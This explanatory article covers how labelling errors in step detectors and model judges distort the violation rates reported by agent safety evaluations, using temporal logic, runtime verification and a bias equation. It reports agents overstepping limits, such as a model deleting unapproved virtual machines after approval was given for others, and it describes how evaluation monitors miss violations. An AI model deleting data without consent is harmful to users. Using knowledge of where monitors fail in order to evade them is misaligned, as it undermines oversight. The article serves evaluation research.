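# How errors in predicate detectors bias measured violation rates in agent safety evaluations

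## What does an agent safety evaluation count when it reports a violation rate?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and chooses each action itself until it finishes a task. An agent safety evaluation measures how often an agent does something it should not. The evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks, records each run, checks every record against a rule, and reports the violation rate, which is the share of runs that break the rule.

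Developers publish violation rates in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests of agents working in messaging, email and sales applications under deliberately ambiguous instructions. Without a policy on when to ask the user first, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol had a destructive-action rate of 2.9%, and GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 0.0%. With the policy, both had a rate of 0.0%. The table gives a single figure for each result and no error rate for the grading.

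A person or a program had to decide whether the agent in each run had destroyed data it should have left alone. In many evaluations a second language model makes that kind of decision, and it sometimes makes mistakes, which are then included in the reported percentage. Following a single run from the log to the verdict helps show where these mistakes occur.

### From a log to labels

One example is the rule that an agent may not delete a file unless the user approved the deletion earlier. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports where GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files". Most often, the model had full access to the machine without a sandbox and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory while setting up a temporary directory.

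Here is an invented run of six steps, in which an agent tidies a project folder.

| Step | What the agent does, and what comes back | approve | delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folder; gets twelve file names | no | no |
| 2 | Opens old_draft.txt; gets its text | no | no |
| 3 | Asks whether it may delete old_draft.txt; the user answers "go ahead" | yes | no |
| 4 | Checks whether another program has the file open; none has | no | no |
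| 5 | Deletes old_draft.txt; the system confirms | no | yes |
| 6 | Reports that the folder is tidy; the user thanks it | no | no |

The whole record is a *trajectory*, which is one run of the agent as a sequence of steps. Each step consists of an action and whatever it returned. The two right-hand columns hold *predicates*, which are yes-or-no statements about a single step, in this case "the user approves the deletion here" and "the agent deletes a file here". A *detector* is a learned model that fills in such a column.

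Filling in the table's columns is harder than it looks. An agent can destroy a file without a delete command by overwriting it or moving another file on top of it. Whether "go ahead" is an approval depends on the question before it, so a detector for *approve* needs the earlier conversation as well as the user's words.

The approval must also cover the specific file being deleted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a real run in which a user approved the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead and ran destructive cleanup on them without asking. An evaluator whose *approve* column records only that some approval was given would pass this run. The problem doesn't arise in the invented log, which contains a single deletion, but a usable version of the rule needs a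 separate pair of predicates for each file.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Neither column settles on its own whether the agent broke the rule, because the rule is about order. A rule about the order or timing of predicates across a trajectory is a *temporal property*. A common language for writing one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. LTL adds a few operators to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Four of them are enough here:

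- □p, *always p*: p holds at this step and at every later one.
- ◇p, *eventually p*: p holds at this step or at some later one.
- p U q, *p until q*: q holds at this step or some later one, and p holds at every step before that.
- ◆p, *once p*: p held at this step or at some earlier one.

With these the rule fits on one line:

□(delete → ◆approve)

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) check recorded agent runs against the rule that whenever an agent takes a destructive action, such as deleting a file, the user must have approved at that step or earlier. One of their logs consists of four tool calls: a database search, a read, a call named confirm_for_deletion, and a delete. Their software reduces the log to two events, an approval followed by a destructive action, and reports no violation.

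Some tools support only the operators that look forward. For those, the same rule reads

(¬delete U approve) ∨ □¬delete

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Either the agent deletes nothing until the user approves, or it never deletes anything at all. The second half covers runs in which no approval ever comes, since *until* on its own requires the approval to arrive at some point. The two formulas agree on every trajectory. Both also accept an approval in the same step as the deletion, so an evaluator whose steps can contain both needs a stricter version.

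A *verdict* is the conclusion that a trajectory violates or does not violate a temporal property. While a run is in progress, the verdict can be *undecided*, *satisfied* or *violated*. After step 2 of the log it is undecided, because the agent could still delete the file without asking. After step 3 it is satisfied, because the approval has arrived and nothing the agent does later can make this formula false. If the agent had instead deleted the file at step 3 and asked about it at step 5, the verdict would have become violated at step 3 and stayed there even after the user approved, because both runs contain one approval and one deletion but the property depends on their order.

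Some rules can stay undecided forever. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a company that must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. As long as an invoice is unpaid, the company may still pay it. To report a violation rate, an evaluator has to classify the run as a pass or a violation when the log stops, and a common solution is to assume that nothing happens after the last step. The unpaid invoice then counts as a violation, and a run in which the agent never deleted anything passes a rule against deletion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, builds this convention into its definition of a safety property. *PrefixGuard* (2026) also uses it for six specifications over learned event types, and reports the violation rate of each across all test trajectories.

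The choice of denominator also matters. An agent that does nothing never deletes a file without approval, so its violation rate is zero. Partly for this reason, Dantas and colleagues prefer a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the rule. The idle agent also scores zero on this measure, as it should, because it completes no tasks.

### How TRAC reaches a verdict

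Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC), a method by Alamdari and colleagues, uses a language model to label the steps and a rewriting procedure to handle their order.

The labelling function takes the history of the run so far and returns the set of predicates that hold now. In the experiments, a language model received a piece of text and a predicate, and checked whether the action satisfied the predicate. If the predicate named a tool, the model checked whether the action used that tool. Other mechanisms, such as a trained classifier, a unit test or a person, would work equally well.

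The rewriting half is called *progression*. It takes the current formula and the labels of the current step, and returns a new formula that describes what the rest of the run must satisfy. A bare predicate becomes True or False according to its label. The operators unfold into a part about now and a part about later:

- □p becomes "p now, and □p from the next step on".
- ◇p becomes "p now, or ◇p from the next step on".
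- p U q becomes "q now, or else p now and p U q from the next step on".

TRAC simplifies the result and carries it to the next step. If the formula has shrunk to False, the verdict is violated; if it has shrunk to True, satisfied; otherwise the run is undecided. On the file-deletion log this gives:

| Step | Predicates that hold | Formula for the rest of the run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (¬delete U approve) ∨ □¬delete | undecided |
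| 2 | none | (¬delete U approve) ∨ □¬delete | undecided |
| 3 | approve | True | satisfied |
| 4 | none | True | satisfied |
| 5 | delete | True | satisfied |
| 6 | none | True | satisfied |

At steps 1 and 2, "approve now" is False and "no deletion now" is True, so the formula stays the same. At step 3, "approve now" is True, which makes the *until* half True and therefore the whole formula True. In the swapped run, the agent deletes the file at step 3, where "approve now" and "no deletion now" are both False, so the *until* half becomes False. The deletion also makes the half that required no deletions ever False, so the verdict is "violated". Whenever the formula changes, TRAC stores the step, its labels and the new formula so that a person can later see where the run went wrong.

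Alamdari and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant proposition and never a wrong one. Under that condition, if TRAC returns *violated*, no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, and if it returns *satisfied*, no continuation can violate it. But TRAC can also return *undecided* when the outcome is already settled. For example, the formula □p ∧ ◇¬p (p always holds, and p eventually fails) is a contradiction, yet progression leaves it unchanged for as long as p holds, so TRAC keeps returning *undecided*. Such formulas are rare in real specifications, so this is a minor defect.

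The condition about labels is not always met. The paper lists labelling errors among the method's limitations, and in its experiments language models labelled steps with an accuracy between 77% and 99%, depending on the model and the environment. It also offers a variant that resets the formula after each verdict, partly to deal with noisy labels. But the rewriting treats wrong labels the same way as correct ones. If a detector misses the "go ahead" at step 3 of the log, progression returns False at step 5, and a run in which the user had agreed is counted as a violation.

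The *true* violation rate is the share of trajectories that violate the property when every label is correct. The *measured* rate is the share an evaluator calculates from the labels or verdicts of actual detectors and judges. Evaluators publish the measured rate, but the theorem applies only to the true rate, and its proof does not bound the difference between them.

### Where the labels come from

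Evaluations can get close to perfect labels by taking them from the environment. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. Predicates such as "the oven is on" or "a paper towel is near the oven" are facts about the simulator's state, and the paper treats the labelling function as "assumed given". Each agent attempted each task five times, and a checker merged the attempts into a tree and searched its branches for violations. Subtracting the share of safe trajectories from 100% gives violation rates of 32.7% for GPT-5.5, 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

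Labelling error should have little effect on those figures. The drawback is that a rule can cover only what the simulator tracks, so Zhan and colleagues leave out rules with time limits.

This solution covers only half of the file-deletion rule. A test harness can establish that a file is gone by comparing the disk before and after each step, but no variable in the environment records whether the user meant to approve the deletion. A model or a person has to interpret what the user wrote.

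Some logs contain no approvals to interpret. Kekatos and colleagues found none in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The user writes only one message, at the start, so every risky action counts as unapproved. Their five rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). They acknowledge that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. The reported rate of missing approvals therefore measures, in effect, how often agents send email, move money or change settings. Approvals are absent because of the benchmark's design. In τ-bench, where agents and simulated customers converse about flights and purchases, 52.5% of 1,980 trajectories contain a permission before the agent changes any data.

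The same study shows how much labels alone can change a rate. It labelled tool calls by keyword, and two of the patterns were faulty. The string "ack", meant to catch approvals, matched unrelated Slack tools, and some read-only calls were counted as approvals or payments. Correcting both faults, with the same logs and rules, raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

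Evaluators can also skip step labels and use a *judge*, a model that reads a whole trajectory and returns one verdict. A judge needs no formula, so it suits standards that nobody could write in LTL. The monitor that OpenAI used on simulated coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. However, a judge has to recognise the events and reason about their order at the same time, and when its verdict is wrong, there are no step labels to show which part failed.

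Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs from three text environments, covering package delivery, cooking and simple science experiments. TRAC with a language model as labeller did best, and even with small labelling models it beat the largest judges. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events. On synthetic logs, smaller models began to fail at the pattern "A, and some time later B" once about ten steps separated the two events. Frontier models handled that pattern but lost accuracy on more complicated ones.

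The comparison somewhat favors TRAC. The reference verdicts came from running TRAC itself on perfect labels, so its verdicts could be wrong only because of labelling errors. The judges, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind the models of late 2026, so TRAC's advantage may now be smaller.

### Counting the errors

An evaluator measures how often a detector or judge is wrong by comparing its output with *reference labels*, which are treated as true and usually come from people or from the environment's state. Each comparison has four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented for a *delete* detector run on 1,000 steps, 50 of which contain a real deletion.

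| | Agent deleted a file | Agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the step | 45 (true positives) | 19 (false positives) | 64 |
| Detector does not flag it | 5 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 936 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the probability that the detector flags a real positive, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the probability that it does not flag a real negative, here 931 out of 950, or 98%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are real positives, here 45 out of 64, or about 70%. Machine learning papers, including the one by Alamdari and colleagues, call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

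Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 97.6% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%. When a predicate rarely holds, readers can learn very little from accuracy about missed cases.

Positive predictive value also depends on how rare the predicate is. If the same detector runs on 1,000 steps with only 10 real deletions, it flags 9 of the deletions and about 20 of the other 990 steps. Its positive predictive value drops to 31%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. OpenAI similarly warns in its GPT-5.6 card that the automatic labels for disallowed content may have limited precision, especially for rare behaviours.

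All three quantities can be measured per step or per trajectory, and the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable. The 90% sensitivity above is per step. Zhan and colleagues compare their simulator-based checker with a judge, Claude Opus 4.7, and report the judge's error rates per trajectory. The judge labelled 95% of the safe trajectories correctly, which is its specificity, and missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, so its sensitivity was about 17%. They count it as a miss when the judge objected to the wrong part of a run, so its sensitivity may have been higher if only the verdict "unsafe" were counted.

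## How does a wrong label change the verdict on a whole trajectory?

Detectors label individual steps, but evaluators report verdicts on whole trajectories. A wrong label may or may not reverse the verdict, depending on the predicate, the step, and whether the label is a false positive or a false negative.

### One wrong label under the file-deletion rule

In the six-step log, the user approves the deletion at step 3 and the agent deletes the file at step 5, so this *approved run* complies with the rule. In the otherwise identical *refused run*, the user answers "not yet, I may need it" at step 3 and the agent still deletes the file at step 5, which violates the rule.

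If the *delete* detector flags step 2 of the approved run, where the agent only opened the file, the labels show a deletion before any approval and the verdict becomes "violated". The same error at step 4 would not change the verdict, because the agent has approval by then.

Missing a deletion can instead hide a violation. If the detector misses the deletion at step 5 of the refused run, the labels contain no deletion and the run passes. The same miss doesn't change the verdict on the approved run, because the user had agreed to the deletion.

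Errors in the *approve* detector have the opposite effects. A false positive, such as labeling "not yet, I may need it" as consent, hides the violation in the refused run. A false negative, such as missing the "go ahead" in the approved run, causes a permitted deletion to be counted as a violation.

| Error | Possible effect | When the verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| False *delete* | Creates a violation | An approval comes earlier or in the same step, or the run already violates the rule |
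| Missed *delete* | Hides a violation | The user had approved the deletion, or another unapproved deletion remains |
| False *approve* | Hides a violation | It comes after the first unapproved deletion, or the run complies anyway |
| Missed *approve* | Creates a violation | No deletion follows, or another approval comes before the first deletion |

Each run has twelve labels, one for each predicate at each step. In the approved run, three of the twelve possible single errors change the verdict: a false deletion at step 1 or step 2, and a missed approval at step 3. In the refused run, six change it: a missed deletion at step 5, and a false approval at any step from 1 to 5.

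Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. In the approved run, nothing after step 3 affects the verdict, so it would be correct even if the detectors got all six labels at steps 4 to 6 wrong, which would put their accuracy at 50%. If they missed only the "go ahead", their accuracy would be 92% but the verdict would be wrong.

An error can also make the explanation wrong without changing the verdict. If the *delete* detector flags step 2 of the refused run, where the agent reads a file, the run still counts as a violation, but TRAC reports the violation at the wrong step.

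### Which errors create violations

The position of a predicate in the formula determines whether a false positive creates violations or hides them. Since "if a then b" means "not a, or b", the rule is the same as

□(¬delete ∨ ◆approve)

A predicate appears *positively* if it stands under an even number of negations (zero counts as even) and *negatively* if the number is odd. Here *approve* appears positively and *delete* negatively. The general rule is:

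- For a predicate that appears only positively, a false positive can hide a violation but never create one, and a miss can create one but never hide one.
- For a predicate that appears only negatively, a false positive can create a violation but never hide one, and a miss can hide one but never create one.

This holds because, with "and", "or", *always*, *eventually*, *until* and *once*, making the parts true at more steps can change the whole formula from false to true but not from true to false. Each negation reverses the direction, so an even number of negations leaves it unchanged. Each predicate keeps its sign in the version of the rule that uses only forward-looking operators, (¬delete U approve) ∨ □¬delete.

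Some specifications use the same predicate both positively and negatively. In the science environment that Alamdari and colleagues used, an agent that enters a room must look around in the next step, and it must not look around twice in a row. These rules are □(enter → ○look) and □(look → ○¬look), where ○p means "p holds at the next step". If an evaluator counts a run as a violation when it breaks either rule, a false *look* label can hide the agent's failure to look around after entering a room, or create a forbidden repetition when it falls next to a real look.

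Several errors in one run can also cancel out. If the detector falsely detects an approval at step 1 of the approved run and a deletion at step 2, the verdict is still correct because the deletion appears to have been approved.

Most detectors produce a score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold for a flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. For *delete*, this means fewer hidden violations and more spurious ones, while for *approve* it means the reverse. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid overlooking violations should therefore set a low threshold for *delete* and a high one for *approve*, so that only clear consent is flagged as approval.

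### Labels one step early or late

A detector can recognise an event but assign it to the wrong step. For example, an agent may issue a delete command in one step and receive the confirmation in the next, and the detector may flag either step. A misplaced label amounts to two errors, a miss at the correct step and a false positive at a neighbouring one, so it can hide a real violation or report one that didn't happen.

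Most shifts of this kind don't change the verdict under the file-deletion rule. In the approved run, the deletion comes two steps after the approval, so moving either label by one step never puts the deletion first. The verdict can change when the two events are in adjacent steps. Suppose the agent deletes the file at step 3 and the user approves only at step 4. If the *approve* label is one step early, it falls on the same step as the deletion, which satisfies the formula, and the violation is missed. The stricter version of the rule, which requires the approval in an earlier step, can instead produce a false violation. This happens if the user approves at step 3 and the agent deletes at step 4, but the *approve* label is one step late.

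Rules with deadlines are more sensitive to mistimed labels. In the cooking environment of Alamdari and colleagues, an agent that takes the knife must use it within the next four steps. If the agent chops something at the fourth step but the label comes one step late, the compliant run is counted as a violation. If the agent chops at the fifth step but the label comes one step early, the violation is counted as compliant. In their science environment, an agent that opens a door must go through it in the next step. A one-step shift in either label makes a compliant run count as a violation, unless both labels shift together.

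### How errors accumulate over a long run

Real runs can take hundreds of steps, not just six as in the log above, and the detector can err at each one. The simplest case is the rule "p never happens", or □¬p. An evaluator might use it to check that an agent that should only read files never deletes any.

A clean run passes only if the detector leaves every one of its steps unflagged. Let s be the step specificity. If errors at different steps are independent, the detector leaves all T steps unflagged with probability s × s × … × s, or s^T. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

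1 − s^T

| Steps in the run | False alarms at step specificity 0.99 | False alarms at step specificity 0.999 | Step specificity that keeps false alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.999 |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.9998 |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 0.99995 |

A detector with a step specificity of 99% wrongly counts 39% of clean 50-step runs and 87% of clean 200-step runs as violations. The invented *delete* detector, with a step specificity of 98%, would raise a false alarm in 64% of clean 50-step runs. To keep false alarms to 1% of clean 50-step runs, a detector can wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 clean steps.

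Now suppose that p really happens at exactly one step, and let r be the step sensitivity. The run passes only if the detector misses the real event and also leaves the other T − 1 steps unflagged, so the probability that the run counts as a violation is

1 − (1 − r) × s^(T−1)

With r = 0.80 and s = 0.99, this gives a sensitivity per trajectory of about 88% for a 50-step run. This is higher than the 80% sensitivity per step only because, in about 8% of these runs, the detector misses the real violation but flags a step with no violation, which happens to make the verdict correct.

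The detector can also flag an earlier step by mistake before it finds the real violation. If the real violation is at step 25 of 50, the first flagged step is a different one in about a quarter of runs. Someone who checks only the first flagged step may conclude that the run was clean and discard a true violation.

At 200 steps, the same detector flags 97% of the runs with one real violation and 87% of the clean ones, so a flag hardly distinguishes them.

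Length has the opposite effect on a rule that requires something to happen, making longer runs look more compliant. Under the rule "the agent eventually pays the invoice" (◇p), a run in which the agent never pays is a violation, but a single false "paid" label at any step hides it. The probability of this is again 1 − s^T, so at a step specificity of 0.99 the evaluator misses 39% of such violations at 50 steps and 87% at 200. If the agent does pay once, the run is wrongly counted as a violation only when the detector misses the payment and raises no false flag at any other step. With a step sensitivity of 0.80, that happens in about 12% of 50-step runs and less than 3% of 200-step runs.

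The file-deletion rule combines the two patterns, and how much each one matters depends on when events occur in the run. A false *delete* can cause a false violation only before the user approves. If the user approves at step 3 and the *approve* detector is perfect, a *delete* detector with a step specificity of 0.99 has two steps at which it can raise a false alarm, and it does so in 2% of runs. If the user approves at step 40, it does so in 32% of runs.

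A false approval can hide a violation only if it occurs at or before the step of the unapproved deletion. With an *approve* detector of the same step specificity, the chance of this is 5% for a deletion at step 5 and 39% for a deletion at step 50. The same detectors therefore have different error rates on agents that ask and act early than on agents that do so late.

### When errors cluster

These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, which is rarely quite true. A detector that misreads a phrase or a tool name will probably misread it each time it appears. In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, the keyword pattern "ack" wrongly matched Slack tools, so it could fail repeatedly in runs that used those tools and never in runs that did not.

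False alarms accumulate less with run length when the detector's errors are clustered in certain runs. For example, a detector might have a step specificity of 0.90 on the one task in ten whose logs contain something confusing, and make no false positives on the rest. Its average step specificity is still 0.99, but the false-alarm rate on clean runs is about 10% at both 50 and 200 steps, because almost all the confusing runs already have a false flag by step 50 and the others never get one. In the extreme case, if a detector with the same average specificity errs on either every step of a clean run or none, the false-alarm rate is 1% at any length.

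A detector is also less likely to catch a run with repeated violations when its errors cluster. If an agent deletes three files without approval and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each deletion, it catches at least one in 99% of such runs. If it misses all three whenever it misses one, because the agent used an unfamiliar command each time, it catches at least one in only 80% of runs.

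Some indirect evidence suggests that labelling errors are systematic. Alamdari and colleagues had six language models, from the small Qwen-7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the package-delivery logs, and all six were between 77% and 79% accurate. Larger models should make fewer random errors, so the six probably got many of the same labels wrong. However, the paper does not break the errors down by run, and an evaluator needs that breakdown to calculate trajectory error rates from step error rates.

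### Requiring two detections, and resetting after a verdict

Counting an event only if the detector flags two consecutive steps can suppress isolated false flags. With independent errors and a step specificity of 0.99, the probability of a false pair at any given position is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The false-alarm rate for "p never happens" drops from 39% to about 0.5% in clean 50-step runs, and from 87% to about 2% in clean 200-step runs.

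The rule misses more real events when they are short. A deletion usually takes one step, so the rule counts it only if a false flag falls next to it. With a step sensitivity of 0.80, the rule lowers the share of 50-step runs with one real deletion that count as violations from 88% to about 2%. The chance of two flags in a row is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%, for an event that lasts two steps, and about 94% for one that lasts five. The rule suits lasting conditions, such as an oven that stays on, and is nearly useless for deletions.

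Clustered errors also reduce the gain. If a confusing log entry affects two neighbouring steps, the detector may flag both, and the second flag adds no evidence.

Another response to noisy labels is TRAC's variant with reset, which restores the original formula after each definite verdict and continues. Alamdari and colleagues propose it for checking "reasonable compliance" and counting how often an agent breaks a rule.

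Counting violations can distinguish cases that a yes-or-no verdict treats as the same. Under the rule "p never happens", a detector with a step specificity of 0.99 raises an average of 0.5 false flags in a clean 50-step run. If the agent breaks the rule ten times, a step sensitivity of 0.80 gives about eight correct flags. But resetting the monitor to count further violations does not remove a false flag. If the evaluator still counts every run with at least one flagged violation, the violation rate is no more accurate than before.

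The reset causes a more serious problem for the file-deletion rule, because the published algorithm resets after "satisfied" as well as after "violated". In the approved run, the variant returns "satisfied" at step 3 and restores (¬delete U approve) ∨ □¬delete, which contains no record of the approval. When the agent deletes the file at step 5, the formula becomes False and the verdict is "violated", even though all the labels were correct. With this formula, the variant flags every deletion unless the user approves in the same step.

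A monitor can avoid this by storing whether the user has approved yet and keeping that information across resets. It can then check "if delete, then once approve" at each step and count the failures.

Alamdari and colleagues audit other rules about order, including one that requires the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it into a box. Their reference verdicts come from the same variant, so comparing the two sets of verdicts would not reveal a distortion that the reset introduced into both.

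### Which verdicts survive noise

Engineers who monitor distributed software and spacecraft face a related problem in *runtime verification*, which checks a running system against temporal properties. Messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. A monitor that treats an incomplete stream of events as complete can miss a violation or declare a false one, according to *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020).

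A monitor can withhold its verdict when messages are missing. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a logic with a third truth value, so that the monitor's conclusions remain sound when messages are late or lost. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) likewise requires a verdict to remain correct when the missing information arrives. This works if the monitor can detect that something is missing. But a detector's wrong "no" looks exactly like a correct one, so the monitor cannot detect the error and withhold its verdict.

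*What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) studies which verdicts remain correct when the monitor cannot locate the noise. It calls a verdict *trustworthy* under a kind of noise if that noise can never make it wrong, and a property *immune* if the noise never changes its verdict.

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, express these ideas in a logic called EDMon, short for epistemic dynamic logic for monitorability. It extends LTL with operators for what a monitor has received and what that settles. DA means that the steps so far settle that A holds, whatever comes later. [μ⁻]A means that A holds for every sequence that noise of type μ could have turned into the received one. A "violated" verdict on A is then trustworthy exactly if

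D¬A → [μ⁻]D¬A

is always true. In words, if the received steps settle that the run violates A, then every sequence that could have produced them settles it too.

EDMon has four basic kinds of noise, and each has a counterpart in agent logs. A log can drop a step, record a retried tool call twice, or list parallel calls in the wrong order. A detector error is an example of the fourth kind, *corruption*, which replaces the labels at one step with any others. The following result applies these definitions to three rules from this section.

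| Noise | "p never happens" | "p eventually happens" | No deletion before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | All verdicts survive | All verdicts survive | All verdicts survive |
| Neighbouring steps swapped | All verdicts survive | All verdicts survive | Only "undecided" survives |
| Lost step | Only "violated" survives | Only "satisfied" survives | None survives |
| Corrupted step | None survives | None survives | None survives |

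The entries for lost steps follow from the fact that dropping steps cannot make p appear where it never happened. If the monitor detects p, then p occurred. Ferguson and colleagues prove more generally that if inserting extra steps can never repair a violation, a "violated" verdict is trustworthy when steps go missing. Kauffman and colleagues had stated that the converse also holds, but the EDMon paper gives a counterexample.

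The row for corruption is the important one for detectors, and no useful property is immune to it. Kauffman and colleagues found that a property immune to a single mutation is immune to any number of them. Enough corrupted steps can turn any record into any other record of the same length. A property immune to corruption must therefore give the same verdict on every run, as Ferguson and colleagues prove, so there is no reason to monitor it.

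If the evaluator knows the maximum number of mislabeled steps in a run, enough detections can guarantee that some of the events were real. Ferguson and colleagues show that when at most l steps are mislabeled, k + l detections guarantee at least k real events, and no smaller number is enough. For example, if at most two steps are mislabeled, three flagged deletions prove that at least one was real. A run with no flags may still contain up to two real deletions.

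This worst-case bound is often too strict for agent evaluations. At a step specificity of 0.99, a clean 200-step run contains two false flags on average and often more, so a safe limit on the number of flags has to rise with the length of the run. An agent that deletes a single file will never produce enough flags to reach that limit. For most evaluations, estimating the probability of an error is more useful than requiring certainty.

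A second source of labels can help if it makes different kinds of errors from the first. Ferguson and colleagues consider one channel that may swap two neighbouring steps and another that may corrupt one step. Roughly speaking, if both channels report the same sequence of mutually exclusive events, every event except the last is certain, which neither channel could guarantee alone. For deletions, an evaluator could combine a learned detector with the file system's log.

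Some misses cannot be detected from the labels. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) compare systems in which the observer cannot see an error directly. In one, a visible signal always follows the error, so the observer can work out afterwards that it occurred. In another, runs with and without the error look identical, so no monitor can tell them apart.

A missed deletion may or may not leave evidence later in the log. If the agent tries to open the file and gets "file not found", a hidden-state model, which estimates the true events behind noisy labels, could use that error as evidence of the deletion. If the agent overwrote the file and nobody opened it again, a detector that recognises only delete commands gives the run the same labels as a harmless one.

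### Repeated check-ups in cancer research

Medical researchers face the same asymmetry when they check patients for disease progression at repeated visits. Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time from the start of treatment until the disease progresses or the patient dies. A false positive at any visit ends that period too early, just as one false flag is enough to label a whole trajectory "violated". A missed progression makes the period look longer than it was.

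Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, simulated both errors for multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells. Each simulated group had 365 patients and a true median progression-free survival of 34.2 months, and they repeated each scenario 1,000 times.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Visits | Average error in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
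| 100% | 80% | Every 28 days | −6.4 months |
| 50% | 100% | Every 28 days | +13 months |
| 50% | 80% | Every 28 days | +4.8 months |
| 50% | 80% | Irregular | +5.9 months |
| 100% | 100% | Irregular | +0.67 months |

Irregular visits alone had little effect, much as labels that arrive a step late have little effect under a rule with no deadline. When both kinds of misclassification occurred together, their effects partly cancelled out, but both still occurred in individual patients.

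The simulation defines sensitivity and specificity per patient. It first assigns an error to a patient and then sets the incorrect progression date, so it does not show errors accumulating from one visit to the next. A specificity of 80% per patient would require a much higher specificity per visit, for the same reason that a long agent run needs a detector with very high specificity.

Ackerman and colleagues also note that only patients whose disease progresses can have a missed progression, so when progression is rare, false positives are more likely to be the main source of error. Their simulation does not test this, because its settings imply that nearly half the patients progress while under observation, and its sensitivity is much lower than its specificity. Missed progressions therefore had the larger effect. In an agent evaluation with a true violation rate of 2%, a detector can miss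 a violation in only 2 of every 100 runs, and the only possible error in the other 98 is a false positive.

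## In which direction is the reported rate wrong, and by how much?

Missed violations lower the reported rate, and false alarms raise it. The net error depends on how often a judge or a set of detectors makes each mistake, and on how many runs really break the rule. Sensitivity and specificity below are per trajectory unless a step is mentioned.

### The bias equation

Suppose 2% of an agent's runs violate the file-deletion rule, and an evaluator grades 1,000 runs with a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The judge flags 18 of the 20 real violations and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 compliant runs (5%). The measured rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

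For any true rate π, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the flagged runs are the violations that the judge catches plus the compliant runs that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Subtracting π gives the bias, the average difference between the measured rate and the true one:

bias = (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) − (1 − Se) × π

The first term is the share of runs with a false alarm and the second is the share with a missed violation. They cancel when

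π = (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. On average, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below the cancelling point and too low when the true rate is above it. For the judge in the example, the cancelling point is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third.

| True rate | Measured rate | Bias, in percentage points | Positive predictive value |
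|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 5.85% | +4.85 | 15% |
| 2% | 6.7% | +4.7 | 27% |
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 90% |
| 40% | 39.0% | −1.0 | 92% |
| 80% | 73.0% | −7.0 | 99% |

The reported rate is correct when the judge misses as many violations as it wrongly flags, even if many of its verdicts are wrong. For example, if 1,000 of 3,000 runs contain violations, and the judge misses 100 of them and wrongly flags 100 compliant runs, it still reports 1,000 violations but gets 200 verdicts wrong.

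An evaluator who knows only that a judge makes both kinds of mistake can't tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low. Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos (2015) reach this conclusion in *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation* for medical studies that record which of two events happened to a patient. When errors go in only one direction, the direction of the bias is clear. For example, HIV clinics often count patients who have died as patients who stopped coming, so they overestimate how many dropped out. But death certificates can attribute breast cancer deaths to other causes and other deaths to breast cancer, so the resulting bias could go either way.

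The judge that Zhan and colleagues tested has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of about 17%, so its false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true violation rate of only 5.7%. If the true rate were 40%, the measured rate would be about 10%.

### Why specificity matters most when violations are rare

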